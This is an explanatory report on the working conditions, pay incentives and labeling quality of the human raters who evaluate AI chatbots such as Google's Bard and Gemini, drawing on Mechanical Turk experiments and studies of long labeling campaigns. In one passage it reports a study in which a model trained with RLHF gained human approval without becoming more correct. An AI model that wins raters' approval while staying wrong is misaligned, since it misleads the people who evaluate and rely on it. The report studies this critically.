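Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, interviewed contractors who checked answers from Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini chatbot. They worked for Appen, Accenture and other outsourcing firms, for as little as $14 an hour. Internal documents that Bloomberg saw set deadlines as short as three minutes for checking an answer. Workers without medical or legal training said they judged answers on medication doses and state laws. Ed Stackhouse, an Appen worker, wrote to the US Congress that the required speed could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product.

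Raters were told to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and they did not have to do a rigorous fact check when rating helpfulness. One sample answer gave the wrong year for a film, which counted as a minor error under the instructions, so a rater who let it pass was following the rules. Giving raters more time would not fix this unless Google also changed the instructions.

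Google denied that an automated system flagged workers for exceeding time targets. It said that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation, and that its suppliers set pay and working conditions.

GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi, began rating Google's AI products in May 2023 with 25 "super raters", who usually had a master's or doctoral degree. By 2025 it employed about 1,400 raters under its contract with Google, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). One rater hired through a staffing agency told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checked facts all day, had five minutes per task, and that her times were closely monitored. Another said that a manager had warned raters to get their times down or lose the project.

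Tangermann summarizes similar interviews from The Guardian in *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army*. One rater said she was under pressure to work faster while checking material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer. These accounts are consistent with the documents about Bard, but none includes a comparison of the raters' decisions with checked answers.

The table estimates how much checking a timer allows, and includes longer limits for comparison. It assumes a 500-word answer with ten factual claims, one of them false. The rater reads at 240 words a minute, so reading the answer takes just over two minutes. The rater picks claims to check at random, and each check takes one minute. The table ignores the time needed to consult the instructions and enter a rating.

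| Time limit | Left after reading one answer | Claims checked | Chance of checking the false claim | Left after reading two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0:55 | 0 | 0% | None |
| 5 minutes | 2:55 | 2 | 20% | 0:50 |
| 10 minutes | 7:55 | 7 | 70% | 5:50 |
| 15 minutes | 12:55 | 10 | 100% | 10:50 |
| 30 minutes | 27:55 | 10 | 100% | 25:50 |

Real raters would do better if they recognized a suspicious claim and checked it first, and worse if claims took longer to check, as medical ones often would. Some tasks also ask raters to compare two answers, and three minutes is too short even to read 1,000 words.

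The way an employer combines ratings affects how often errors get through. With a five-minute limit, each rater in this example misses the false claim 80% of the time, and a majority vote of five would miss it 94% of the time. If a single objection were enough to send the answer to a specialist, five raters would miss the claim only 33% of the time, because they would check different claims. The specialist would also receive more correct answers, but that may be acceptable for medical advice.

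### Rating unfamiliar topics

Until late 2024, GlobalLogic's raters could skip prompts that required expertise they did not have. New instructions told them instead to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note about their lack of expertise, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which cites TechCrunch. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the prompt to someone better qualified.

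Google replied that raters also judge style and format, which may not require expertise. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) accepts that raters assess more than technical accuracy, but still finds the change worrying. The effect of the change depends largely on how Google uses the notes and whether it scores content and style separately. If a rater gives one overall score, a well-written but false answer could score highly because the rater can judge only its style.

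The possible damage is easy to underestimate from the average error rate alone. Suppose raters make errors on 10% of familiar prompts and 40% of unfamiliar ones, and one prompt in five is unfamiliar. Their overall error rate is 16% if they rate every prompt, compared with 10% if they skip the unfamiliar ones. When they rate every prompt, half of their errors come from the unfamiliar fifth, where users are least able to notice a mistake.

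Google also said that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and, in aggregate, help it measure how well its systems work. Some workers described a more direct role. Ricardo Levario, one of the first super raters, told Fraizer that he rewrote AI responses and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. Another rater said she worked on training Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent content.

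Systematic error would matter even if Google used the ratings only for measurement. A constant bias toward approval does little harm when a developer compares two versions of a model, because it raises both scores. But in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the bias grew after RLHF. Approval rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness hardly changed, so a developer who relied on the ratings would have seen a mostly illusory improvement.

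### Pay, estimated times and unpaid overruns

Generalist raters at GlobalLogic started at $16 an hour and super raters at $20 or more, according to Fraizer. Workers hired through staffing agencies received about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*, a summary of a WIRED report, puts pay at $28 to $32 for the original full-time super raters and $18 to $22 for later hires through contractors. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer, and Google said that Hitachi, as the employer, was responsible for working conditions.

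Fear of dismissal can make raters rush, even though an hourly wage does not by itself reward speed. GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of workers in early 2025. One contractor told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the layoffs left raters little choice but to meet the estimated time, even when everyone knew it was unrealistic.

In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% of respondents had to meet a time estimate for their tasks. More than 60% said they skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because the time was too short, and 33% did so often every week. Skipping can protect quality if the task reaches someone with more time. The two groups recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints, so these shares may not hold for data workers in general.

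Several workers said they were not paid for time over the limit. A worker at Telus, another outsourcing firm, described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video was three hours long. At normal speed, a worker could watch less than 3% of such a video in that time. The worker believed that someone who took ten minutes would still be paid for only five. At the $12 to $14 an hour that a colleague reported for Telus, they would effectively earn $6 to $7 an hour. The obvious way to avoid this is to skim the video and approve it if nothing looks wrong, which would lead to more missed violations.

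Unpaid time could also increase false alarms. A former worker at Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, described two-hour tasks that paid nothing unless the worker got a model to misbehave before time ran out. Someone with ten minutes left would have a strong reason to count a borderline output as misbehavior. This is an inference from the payment rule, and the worker did not report doing it.

Reports from 2026 suggest that such conditions are common on platforms that supply workers to AI developers. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) cites the journalist Josh Dzieza's interviews with more than 30 platform workers, nearly all of whom described rising demands, less time per task and falling pay. One designer labeled videos for Meta at $21 an hour until the project ended, and days later the same work reappeared under another name at $16.

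Labelers offered higher pay do not necessarily have more control over their time. Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for US doctors, but its terms allow it to delay or suspend payment during an investigation. Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses, while denying that they broke the law. The court had not given final approval by November 17, 2026. A separate lawsuit alleges that Mercor, which recruits experts for AI training, deducted hours before paying them. These cases concern wages and do not establish that the labels were wrong.

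The firms may already have the data to measure the effect of a shorter timer. GlobalLogic expects raters to reach 97% accuracy, and a Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the firm scores raters every week on quality-control tasks. Telus workers also use software that times each task. A firm could compare accuracy on similar control tasks before and after it shortened the timer, provided that the tasks were hard enough and their reference answers reliable. It would need to compare the same workers, because new recruits could also lower accuracy. In the project Bianet describes, the workforce tripled while the client cut the time per task.

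## Pay experiments on Mechanical Turk

Raters' accounts connect low pay with hurried work, but they can't show how much error the pay causes. Experiments on Mechanical Turk provide better evidence, because researchers can offer workers different pay for the same task and compare their answers with the known correct ones. Hardly any of these tasks involve harmful content, however, and most workers looked for typos, differences between pictures or signs of distant planets.

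### What a piece rate rewards

At 5 cents an item, a labeler who spends 30 seconds on each judgment finishes 120 items and earns $6 an hour. One who spends 10 seconds finishes 360 and earns $18. Suppose the careful labeler makes no mistakes, the hurried one gets 20% of items wrong, and the employer audits 5% of the work. The employer then catches an average of 360 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 3.6 of the hurried labeler's errors every hour. The penalty for each caught error would have to be about $3.33, or 67 times the item's pay, to cancel the extra $12. If the employer only withheld the 5 cents for those items, the hurried labeler would still earn $17.82 an hour.

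Careful labelers make mistakes too. If they are wrong on 10% of items and glancing raises this to 30%, the break-even penalty falls to $2.50, but both labelers then take home only $4.50 an hour. The employer could also lower the penalty by auditing more. In the original example, auditing 20% of items lowers it to 83 cents and auditing everything to 17 cents, though someone then has to judge every item a second time.

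Doubling the piece rate to 10 cents an item does not make care more attractive. The careful labeler then earns $12 an hour and the hurried one $36, which is twice the previous gap, so the penalty needed to deter hurrying also doubles. An hourly wage removes the reward for speed, unless the employer brings it back with a timer, as the firms that employ Google's raters do.

A single piece rate also pays the least per hour for the items that need the most thought. In the example, an item that takes two minutes to judge properly pays $1.50 an hour. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of ways to measure agreement between labelers, calls uniform pay per item a problem for this reason. Lim, Larson and colleagues note in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* that flat rates also produce very unequal hourly pay because some people work faster than others. A labeler who earns a lot under a piece rate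 is therefore not necessarily careless.

The example leaves out that employers on Mechanical Turk can reject a piece of work. A rejection costs the worker the payment and lowers an approval rating that other employers use to screen applicants. A worker who expects a rejection to cost more than a few dollars in future work may already earn more by being careful.

### Which errors each payment scheme produced

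*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) tested whether workers respond to such incentives. The task came from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers search Kepler space telescope data for planets around other stars. When a planet passes in front of its star, the star dims slightly, causing a dip in its light curve, the graph of its brightness. Workers drew a box around every dip they thought a planet had caused. Simulated dips in 250 of the 1,000 light curves provided known answers.

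The experiment randomly assigned 356 workers to be paid per mark, per light curve or per minute. Accuracy did not affect pay. After a pilot in which some workers earned over $30 an hour by marking eagerly, Mao and colleagues adjusted the rates so that hourly earnings would be similar across the three schemes.

| Payment | Seconds per curve | Marks per curve | Simulated dips missed | Marks that were wrong | Hourly earnings |
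|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.97 cents per mark | 28 | 1.90 | 52% | 37% | $4.80 |
| 3.31 cents per curve | 21 | 1.38 | 55% | 34% | $5.58 |
| 8 cents per minute | 35 | 1.35 | 50% | 29% | $4.80 |
| None (volunteers) | 50 | 1.25 | 48% | 34% | None |

Workers paid per mark made the most marks, and more of their marks were wrong. The difference from workers paid by the minute was significant at every level of difficulty except the highest. Workers paid per curve were the fastest and missed the most dips. Among the hardest dips, they missed significantly more than either the volunteers or the workers paid per mark.

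So the direction of error depended on what workers were paid for. In content labeling, paying for each violation found should produce more false alarms, while paying for each item finished should produce more misses. This gives some support to the earlier inference about tasks that paid workers only if they got a model to misbehave.

The overall differences were fairly small. Workers paid by the minute spent 62% longer on each curve than those paid per curve, but the share of dips they missed was only about 4 percentage points lower. Mao and colleagues had limited the worst behavior by requiring at least five seconds per curve and allowing no more than eight marks. Many workers also said they had stopped on their own because they were unsure about the quality of their work, partly out of fear that the employer would reject it.

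The comparison with volunteers is less reliable than the comparison among paid workers, because volunteers used a somewhat different interface and their 50 seconds may include time spent on additional questions. Volunteers missed slightly fewer dips than any paid group, but workers paid by the minute made fewer wrong marks than volunteers did. Paying people does not seem to have made them worse in general.

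### Higher pay and better work

In 2009, Mason and Watts reported two experiments in which Mechanical Turk workers received a fixed payment per task and could do as many tasks as they liked. Higher pay led people to do more tasks, but not to do them better. Mason and Watts attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to judge an amount by the first figure one sees. In a survey after the task, workers said fair pay would be somewhat more than they had received, and the better-paid workers named higher amounts. The better-paid workers apparently felt no more generously treated than the others, so they had no more reason to try hard.

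The piece-rate example predicts the same result without anchoring. A higher rate makes the next item worth more, so a worker gives up more pay by slowing down to improve the current one.

The form of payment did matter. Workers did better work for less money when they were paid only for completing a bundle of tasks (a quota) than when they were paid an equivalent piece rate. Unlike a moderator's daily quota, a bundle with no deadline gives people a reason to keep going but no direct reason to hurry.

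Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, varied bonuses for good performance. In one experiment, workers had three minutes to click a moving target more than 400 times. In the other, they had to find all five differences between two pictures. Each worker did two tasks of the same kind, each paying 1 cent plus a possible bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents. With 100 workers in each group, bonus size had no significant effect on the number of clicks, the number of differences found, or the time workers spent looking.

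Changing the bonus between the two tasks did affect performance. Some workers could earn 32 cents on the first pair of pictures but only 4 on the second. From the first task to the second, the number of differences they found fell by 0.62 relative to workers offered 4 cents both times. When the bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents, the number rose by 0.30 relative to the same group. Yin and colleagues had excluded about a fifth of the workers in the picture experiment because they wrongly answered a question about whether the bonus had changed, so these figures apply to people who noticed.

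This suggests that cutting pay on a labeling project could harm quality even where a lower rate from the start would not have. An employer that reopens a $21 project at $16, as one designer described, takes that risk with any worker who returns. The two tasks lasted only minutes, so they cannot show whether the resentment or disappointment would persist for weeks.

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues found that higher pay can improve quality. They offered workers a base pay of 50 cents to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 inserted typos. Workers who learned after accepting the task that they would get an unconditional extra dollar found 1.3 more typos on average than those who got no extra (p = 0.036).

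They explain this with a model of what workers expect to gain from work of quality q:

p × Pr(paid | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base pay, b is the bonus and c(q) is the cost of effort. The two probabilities are the worker's own beliefs. A worker who thinks the employer might reject poor work can protect the base pay by working carefully, and has more reason to do so when the base pay is higher. To test this, Ho and colleagues promised some proofreaders their pay if they found at least one typo. When no bonus was offered, these workers found 1.5 fewer typos than workers without the promise.

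This model can be reconciled with Mason and Watts's result. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers in the earlier study may have learned from the instructions how much effort the employer expected. The proofreaders in Ho and colleagues' study also had only one article each, whereas the earlier workers could earn more by rushing because they could move straight on to another paid task, as a labeler with a long queue can.

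Perceived fairness might also explain why higher pay sometimes improves work. In *When Does More Money Work?*, Ye, You and Robert (2017) paid 77 US workers 40 cents each and 75 others a dollar each for two short tasks, or about $3 and $7.50 an hour. The better-paid group rated its pay as fairer (3.6 against 2.9 on a five-point scale). Ye and colleagues found that higher pay improved performance through this sense of fairness in a two-minute button-clicking task, but found no such link in a test of whether people had read the instructions.

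The evidence for the link is weak. The simple correlation between pay and clicks was −0.05, with a 95% margin of about ±0.16, so the better-paid group did not click noticeably more. If fairness raised performance, something else about the higher pay must have lowered it. Workers rated fairness only after finishing the tasks, so their performance may have influenced their ratings. Ye and colleagues also ran the pay levels at different times instead of randomly assigning workers who arrived together.

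### Bonuses for quality

Ho and colleagues also offered one group of proofreaders a $1 bonus for finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers had found. This group did about as well as those who got the extra dollar unconditionally, but cost an average of $0.97 per worker instead of $1.50. The same base pay and bonus gave mixed results on other tasks.

| Task | Workers | Effect of a quality bonus | Did people who took longer do better? |
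|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 inserted typos | 1,000 in six groups | 1.3 more typos found | Yes, by 0.42 typos per minute |
| Judging whether 20 pairs of images were identical | 800 invited, in four groups | More correct answers than with any other payment | Yes, by 0.17 pairs per minute |
| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | No significant gain | No |
| Transcribing speech with strong accents | 400 | No significant gain | No |

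Bonuses helped on the tasks where people could do better by trying harder. Handwriting left little room for improvement, since workers without a bonus already got 95% of the words right. On the speech task they got only 75%, but a one-dollar bonus apparently didn't help people recognize words they couldn't make out. The evidence linking time to quality is only a correlation and covers only four tasks, but Ho and colleagues sensibly conclude from it that employers should run a small pilot before offering bonuses, to check whether people who take longer produce better work.

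The bonus also had to be large enough. A 5-cent bonus on base pay of 50 cents did not improve proofreading, while each additional dollar was associated with 1.4 more typos found. This may explain why an earlier experiment with 3-cent bonuses on base pay of 30 cents found little effect. In the study by Yin and colleagues, the bonuses were at least four times the base pay, so even the smallest may have been enough for people to give their full effort. That study had no group without a bonus for comparison.

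The wording of the target mattered as well. There were 20 typos in all, so a bonus for finding at least 5 was nearly the same offer as a bonus for finding 25% of the typos other workers found. But workers with the fixed target found 1.9 fewer typos. They may have treated five as enough, while the others kept looking because they could not know how many typos made up 25%. A bonus for finding every typo the other workers had found produced no significant gain over no bonus, perhaps because some workers gave up.

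Ho and colleagues counted only the real typos that proofreaders found, so their results would not show whether the bonus also made people mark correct words as typos. A labeling firm that rewarded detected violations in the same way could reduce misses without noticing an increase in false alarms.

### Paying for agreement

An employer can pay a bonus for correct answers only if someone knows them. If nobody does, the employer may instead pay labelers for matching the majority. This works well when careful judgment is the best way to predict what others will say, but badly when a labeler knows something the others don't.

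Suppose that a post contains a coded slur. One labeler recognizes it, but expects only 30% of colleagues to. The employer pays a bonus for matching the majority of three other labelers. If each of the three has a 30% chance of marking the post as harmful, the chance that at least two will is about 22%. The labeler therefore has about a 22% chance of earning the bonus with the right answer, and a 78% chance by answering "acceptable". A labeler who wants the bonus will hide the knowledge that made them useful. Agreement will also rise, so the firm's quality statistics will look better.

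The experimental evidence is more favorable to paying workers for agreement than this example is. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 social, financial and mixed incentives on Mechanical Turk. According to a summary in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the control group averaged 2.08 correct answers. A financial penalty for disagreeing with other workers raised that average by almost half an answer. So did the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people to predict their peers' answers and rewards answers that prove more common than predicted. Purely social appeals had no measurable effect.

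The Bayesian Truth Serum can reward the labeler who recognizes the slur. Suppose 30% of labelers recognize it, answer "harmful" and predict that 40% of labelers will do the same, while the rest answer "acceptable" and predict that 10% will answer "harmful". The average prediction is 19%, so "harmful" is more common than predicted and earns the reward, even though most labelers disagreed.

Shaw and colleagues measured gains in accuracy, not just in agreement. However, their questions had correct answers that many workers could find, and a penalty for disagreement should help when the majority is usually right. They also tested so many schemes that one might have done best by chance. The experiment doesn't show how the same penalty would affect judgments of a joke that most labelers misunderstand. There is also no direct evidence that paying for agreement makes such labels worse, so the slur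 example remains a prediction based on the incentive.

*Counting on Consensus* notes that deadlines can also inflate agreement, so a firm that set tight deadlines and paid labelers for agreement would give them two reasons to choose the obvious answer.

Instead of paying for majority agreement, an employer can mix in test items with known answers and pay a bonus to labelers who get enough of them right. Liu, Cai and colleagues applied this method to choices between two chatbot answers in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025). They argue that test items must have near-certain answers and look like ordinary items. A wrong answer is weak evidence of low effort if people would split evenly on the item, and labelers who can spot the tests may try hard only on those.

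Liu and colleagues chose as test items the comparisons about which a reward model was most confident. In an experiment with 90 people from Prolific, a platform for recruiting paid research participants, those who got all of these items right were more accurate on the rest than those who got at least one wrong. The gap was larger than with conventional attention checks such as "Please select the first option". This shows that the test items can identify better labelers, but not that the bonus made anyone better, because the experiment compared people grouped by their own answers.

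The selection method also has a drawback for harm labels, because labelers earn the bonus by agreeing with a reward model that learned from earlier labelers. If those labelers were consistently too lenient toward confident, well-written falsehoods, the model may assign high confidence to some wrong answers, and new labelers would earn the bonus by repeating them. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts check the selected items, which should catch some of these cases. But the selected items are clear-cut, so they don't test how well someone judges borderline items, where threshold errors do most of their damage.

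Adding test items helps less than one might expect, because a labeler who knows that the test measures effort accurately can work just hard enough to pass. In the model that Liu and colleagues analyze, the employer's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test items. Going from 25 test items to 100 reduces this loss by a factor of about 2.4.

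### From typos to harm labels

As of October 2026, no experiment seems to have varied pay for toxicity labels or chatbot preferences. Liu and colleagues use preference labels but do not compare pay levels. Predictions about how pay affects harm labels therefore depend on how closely harm labeling resembles the tasks in the existing pay experiments.

Some content labeling resembles proofreading. A labeler who reads a long conversation more carefully is more likely to notice the one message that contains a threat, and a bonus could encourage that care. Recognizing a slur in an unfamiliar dialect is more like transcribing a strong accent, because a bonus can't give labelers knowledge they lack. More effort may also change nothing when labelers read a joke closely and still disagree about whether it is hateful. Even judging the topic of a news article responds little to effort by the test that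 Ho and colleagues recommend, since Rahbariasl's participants gained little accuracy from spending more time.

The task in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) was somewhat closer to moderation, because workers had to apply a written norm. On Prolific, 307 people judged whether each of 100 building entrances was barrier-free for a wheelchair user. Some received precise rules about steps, doorsteps, ramps and handrails. Others received incomplete rules, or only the general standard that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Half of the workers could earn £3 on top of the £4.50 base payment if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers were correct.

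The bonus raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1%, and workers who could earn it took 27% longer per image. The gain was significant only among those who had the full rules. In theory the incentive was strong, since improving from 75% to 85% accuracy would have raised a worker's chance of the bonus from 53% to 82%. The small gain despite the extra time suggests that many of the workers' errors came from something other than haste.

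Instructions made a much larger difference. Accuracy was 85.6% with full rules, 76.8% with incomplete ones and 74.9% with the general standard. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because one of the researchers had created the reference labels by applying the full rules. Under those rules, a ramp without a handrail is not barrier-free. Someone with only the general standard could reasonably decide that a wheelchair user would manage such a ramp, and Laux and colleagues would count that as an error.

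Harm labels have the same problem. If a platform scores moderators against a detailed policy that they have never seen in full, a bonus will mostly reward those who guess the policy correctly. The experiment suggests that a bonus may make labelers who know the rules slightly more accurate, at least when the employer can say which answers are correct.

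## Agreement and order effects over long labeling campaigns

Most of the pay experiments took each worker minutes or hours, but labeling projects can run for weeks or months. In that time labelers may get tired or bored, learn the task, or slowly change their minds about what counts as harmful. Any of these could change the labels, and it is much easier to detect a change than to explain it.

### Ten weeks of Setswana tweets

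*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) studies one small project in enough detail to test several explanations. Three students, all native Setswana speakers, labeled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They practiced on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements, then labeled the rest in seven batches of 500 at times they chose. The university paid them its standard hourly rate. The labeling software recorded the time of every label.

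In this study, kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The calculation assumes that people choosing at random among five labels would match a fifth of the time, so two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end. More than half of the fall came between the fourth batch (0.82) and the fifth (0.64). Kappa for the whole project was 0.76, which is excellent by a common convention but doesn't show the decline.

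The students also sped up, with the median time between labels falling from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But the biggest speed-up came between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and the pace had leveled off before agreement dropped. The time between labels was also about the same whether or not the students agreed on a tweet, so haste on individual tweets doesn't explain the disagreements.

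Long hours of labeling are also an unlikely cause, since each student spent roughly 9 to 19 hours on the seven batches over ten weeks, at 9 to 20 seconds a tweet. Other work may have tired them. The fifth batch coincided with the end of an academic quarter, when students have many tests and assignments, and the seventh overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. But exams, experience and the students' work schedules all changed together, so the decline can't be attributed to any one of them. With only three students, a change in one person's habits would also affect two of the three pairs being compared.

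Tweet difficulty is hard to rule out as a cause of the rising disagreement in later batches. Agreement was nearly the same for short and long tweets (0.77 and 0.73), but length is a poor measure of irony, which often made negative tweets hard to tell from neutral ones. Pairs of students disagreed over those two labels 1,448 times, against 420 for the next most common confusion. Abdulmumin and colleagues contradict themselves about the later batches, reporting both that confusion between negative and neutral intensified and that it was stable while disagreement rose across all labels. The first pattern would suggest that the students' thresholds had moved apart, and the second that they had become less careful in general.

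### Runs of identical labels

A labeler who stops thinking about each item may repeat the previous answer because that takes the least effort. Survey researchers call this straightlining, and Beck (2025) notes in *Improving Annotation Quality* that it remains underexplored in labeling. One measure of it is the average length of a run, an unbroken series of identical labels. For example, the sequence "neutral, neutral, neutral, negative, neutral" contains three runs with an average length of 1.67.

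The Setswana students' average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. Two students showed the clearest increase and also produced more runs of five or longer from the fifth batch on, when agreement fell. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labeling on autopilot.

Runs also occur by chance. If labels come in random order and label i makes up a share pᵢ of the total, the expected average run is:

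1/(1 − Σpᵢ²)

The final dataset is 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If labels in this mix came in random order, runs of the same label would average 1.62 tweets, with about eight runs of five or longer in every 500 tweets. The average for a single batch would usually fall between 1.5 and 1.75, so 1.7 is unremarkable, but 1.9 is higher than chance would normally produce.

The mix may have changed, though. A student who considered every tweet carefully and labeled 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would still have an average run length of 1.85, with about 16 long runs per batch. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest an alert for averages above 1.8. A better check is to shuffle each labeler's labels many times and see whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones. If they are, the labeler may be repeating answers, or similar tweets may have appeared next to each other.

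### Three labels within a minute

The time between the first and last student's label for a tweet predicted agreement better than anything else in the study.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who worked at the same time had similar energy levels and read borderline cases the same way. They recommend that all labelers finish a batch within a short window, such as 48 hours.

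But the near-perfect agreement in the top row is suspicious. All three students stayed within a minute of each other for a quarter of the dataset. At one tweet every 10 to 20 seconds, that put them at most about three to six tweets apart. They probably arranged to work together, and although the software hid their labels from each other, they could have talked. If they discussed or copied labels, their agreement would be poor evidence of how well each student judged alone. The timestamps aren't enough to tell whether they did.

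If the students stopped working side by side, that could also account for much of the decline in agreement, even if none of them became less careful. Without those 901 tweets, average kappa was about 0.68. A batch in which the students labeled 80% of tweets within the same minute would reach 0.92, the level of the first batch, while a batch with no such tweets would stay near 0.68. Comparing quick and slow matches within the same batch would help test this explanation, but the published comparison pools all batches.

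Longer delays don't seem to have lowered agreement much further. Kappa was 0.64 for the fifth batch, which the students finished within nine days, and 0.60 for the seventh, in which the average tweet took more than 20 days to get its last label.

### Fewer hate speech labels later in a batch

*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzes Kern and colleagues' experiment on task layouts, looking at each tweet's position in its batch of 50. Workers became less likely to label tweets as hate speech or as offensive as they went on. The last tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be called hate speech and 4.5 points less likely to be called offensive.

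The table converts each layout's trend into a percentage-point change over the whole batch. Asterisks mark trends that Beck and colleagues found statistically significant.

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | −1.9 | −5.9* |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | −1.5 | −5.3* |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | −3.4* | −6.8* |
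| Whole batch for hate speech, then for offensive language | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| Whole batch for offensive language, then for hate speech | −5.8* | −3.2 |

Fatigue explains only part of this pattern. Workers who had already labeled the whole batch for offensive language showed the steepest fall in hate speech labels, as expected if they were getting tired. But when workers labeled hate speech first, offensive-language labels hardly fell during the second pass. Beck and colleagues think fatigue or boredom may be the main cause, partly because every layout required two judgments on each of 50 tweets, but they acknowledge that they can't test this with their data.

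Hate speech and offensive-language labels both became rarer as workers labeled more tweets. If tired workers had simply chosen the most frequent answer more often, offensive-language labels should have become more common, because most answers were "no" for hate speech but "yes" for offensive language. Workers may have become desensitized, compared later tweets with worse ones they had already seen, answered "no" to finish sooner, or learned that they had been too strict at the start. Without trusted answers for comparison, nobody can tell whether workers missed more cases or raised fewer false alarms.

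The overall trend is also less certain than the published significance tests imply. Everyone who received a batch saw its tweets in the same order, so milder tweets may have landed near the end by chance. The tests treat all 44,550 labels as independent, although the labels cover only 3,000 tweets. If the share of workers who call a tweet hateful varies between tweets with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the standard error of the hate speech trend would be about 0.0004 per position instead of 0.00015, and the trend (−0.00057) would no longer be significant. An unlucky order can't explain the differences between layouts, since all five used the same order, but those differences are at most slightly larger than their margins of error.

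Beck and colleagues point out that labelers often judge far more than 50 items, which could strengthen the effect. But the effect can't keep growing at the same rate, because labelers would then mark almost no tweets as hate speech by the 500th.

### Workers who stayed for months

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, found that the quality of Mechanical Turk workers' output was very stable over time. Workers described images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked whether question-and-answer pairs were correct. The image description project ran for nine months and the other two for three months each. The table covers workers who completed at least 100 tasks, each of which took a few minutes.

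| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The busiest 1% of workers who described images worked an estimated 45 eight-hour days on average. Workers who checked answers became about 25% faster, going from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4, without losing accuracy.

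Descriptions became somewhat more repetitive, a change that accuracy did not measure. About 7% of the workers who wrote them relied on stock phrases that fit almost any image, and these counted as good work because they were correct.

To find out why quality was stable, Hata and colleagues randomly assigned 1,134 workers to get either at least 70% or at least 96% of recent test items right. Only some workers could see their score. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, so the lenient rule did not make workers careless. The strict rule made many workers leave. Of the 267 who faced it and could see their score, 200 stopped once they fell below 96%.

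Workers who could leave or rest whenever they liked may have stopped before their quality fell, which a moderator on an eight-hour shift can't do. Hata and colleagues also allowed up to two and a half hours for a task that took about four minutes, so their workers were under little time pressure. They tracked accuracy over each worker's whole time on the project. If accuracy dropped in the third hour of every sitting and recovered overnight, the average over months could still look flat.

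Averages can also hide individual declines. Among the 2,571 people who labeled simple photographs in one dataset, *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) identifies nine whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. All nine had passed the attention checks. In a group that large, a few such declines would occur by chance, so these cases are weak evidence of fatigue.

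There is also little evidence for fatigue within a single session of conversation labeling. Henley and Piorkowski (2024), in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, remark that people began to show signs of fatigue after an hour, but they report no measurements of it. Their ten participants labeled chatbot conversations for two 25-minute periods, and all completed more labels in the second. The participants may have felt tired, but the counts suggest that practice outweighed fatigue, at least in its effect on speed.

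### Asking the same person twice

Kappa falls whenever two labelers have different views, a problem that can be avoided by having the same person label items twice. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends such checks and mentions no earlier hate speech project that used them. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran later had people label hate speech twice for *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (2023). The labelers agreed with themselves significantly less than dataset builders implicitly assume.

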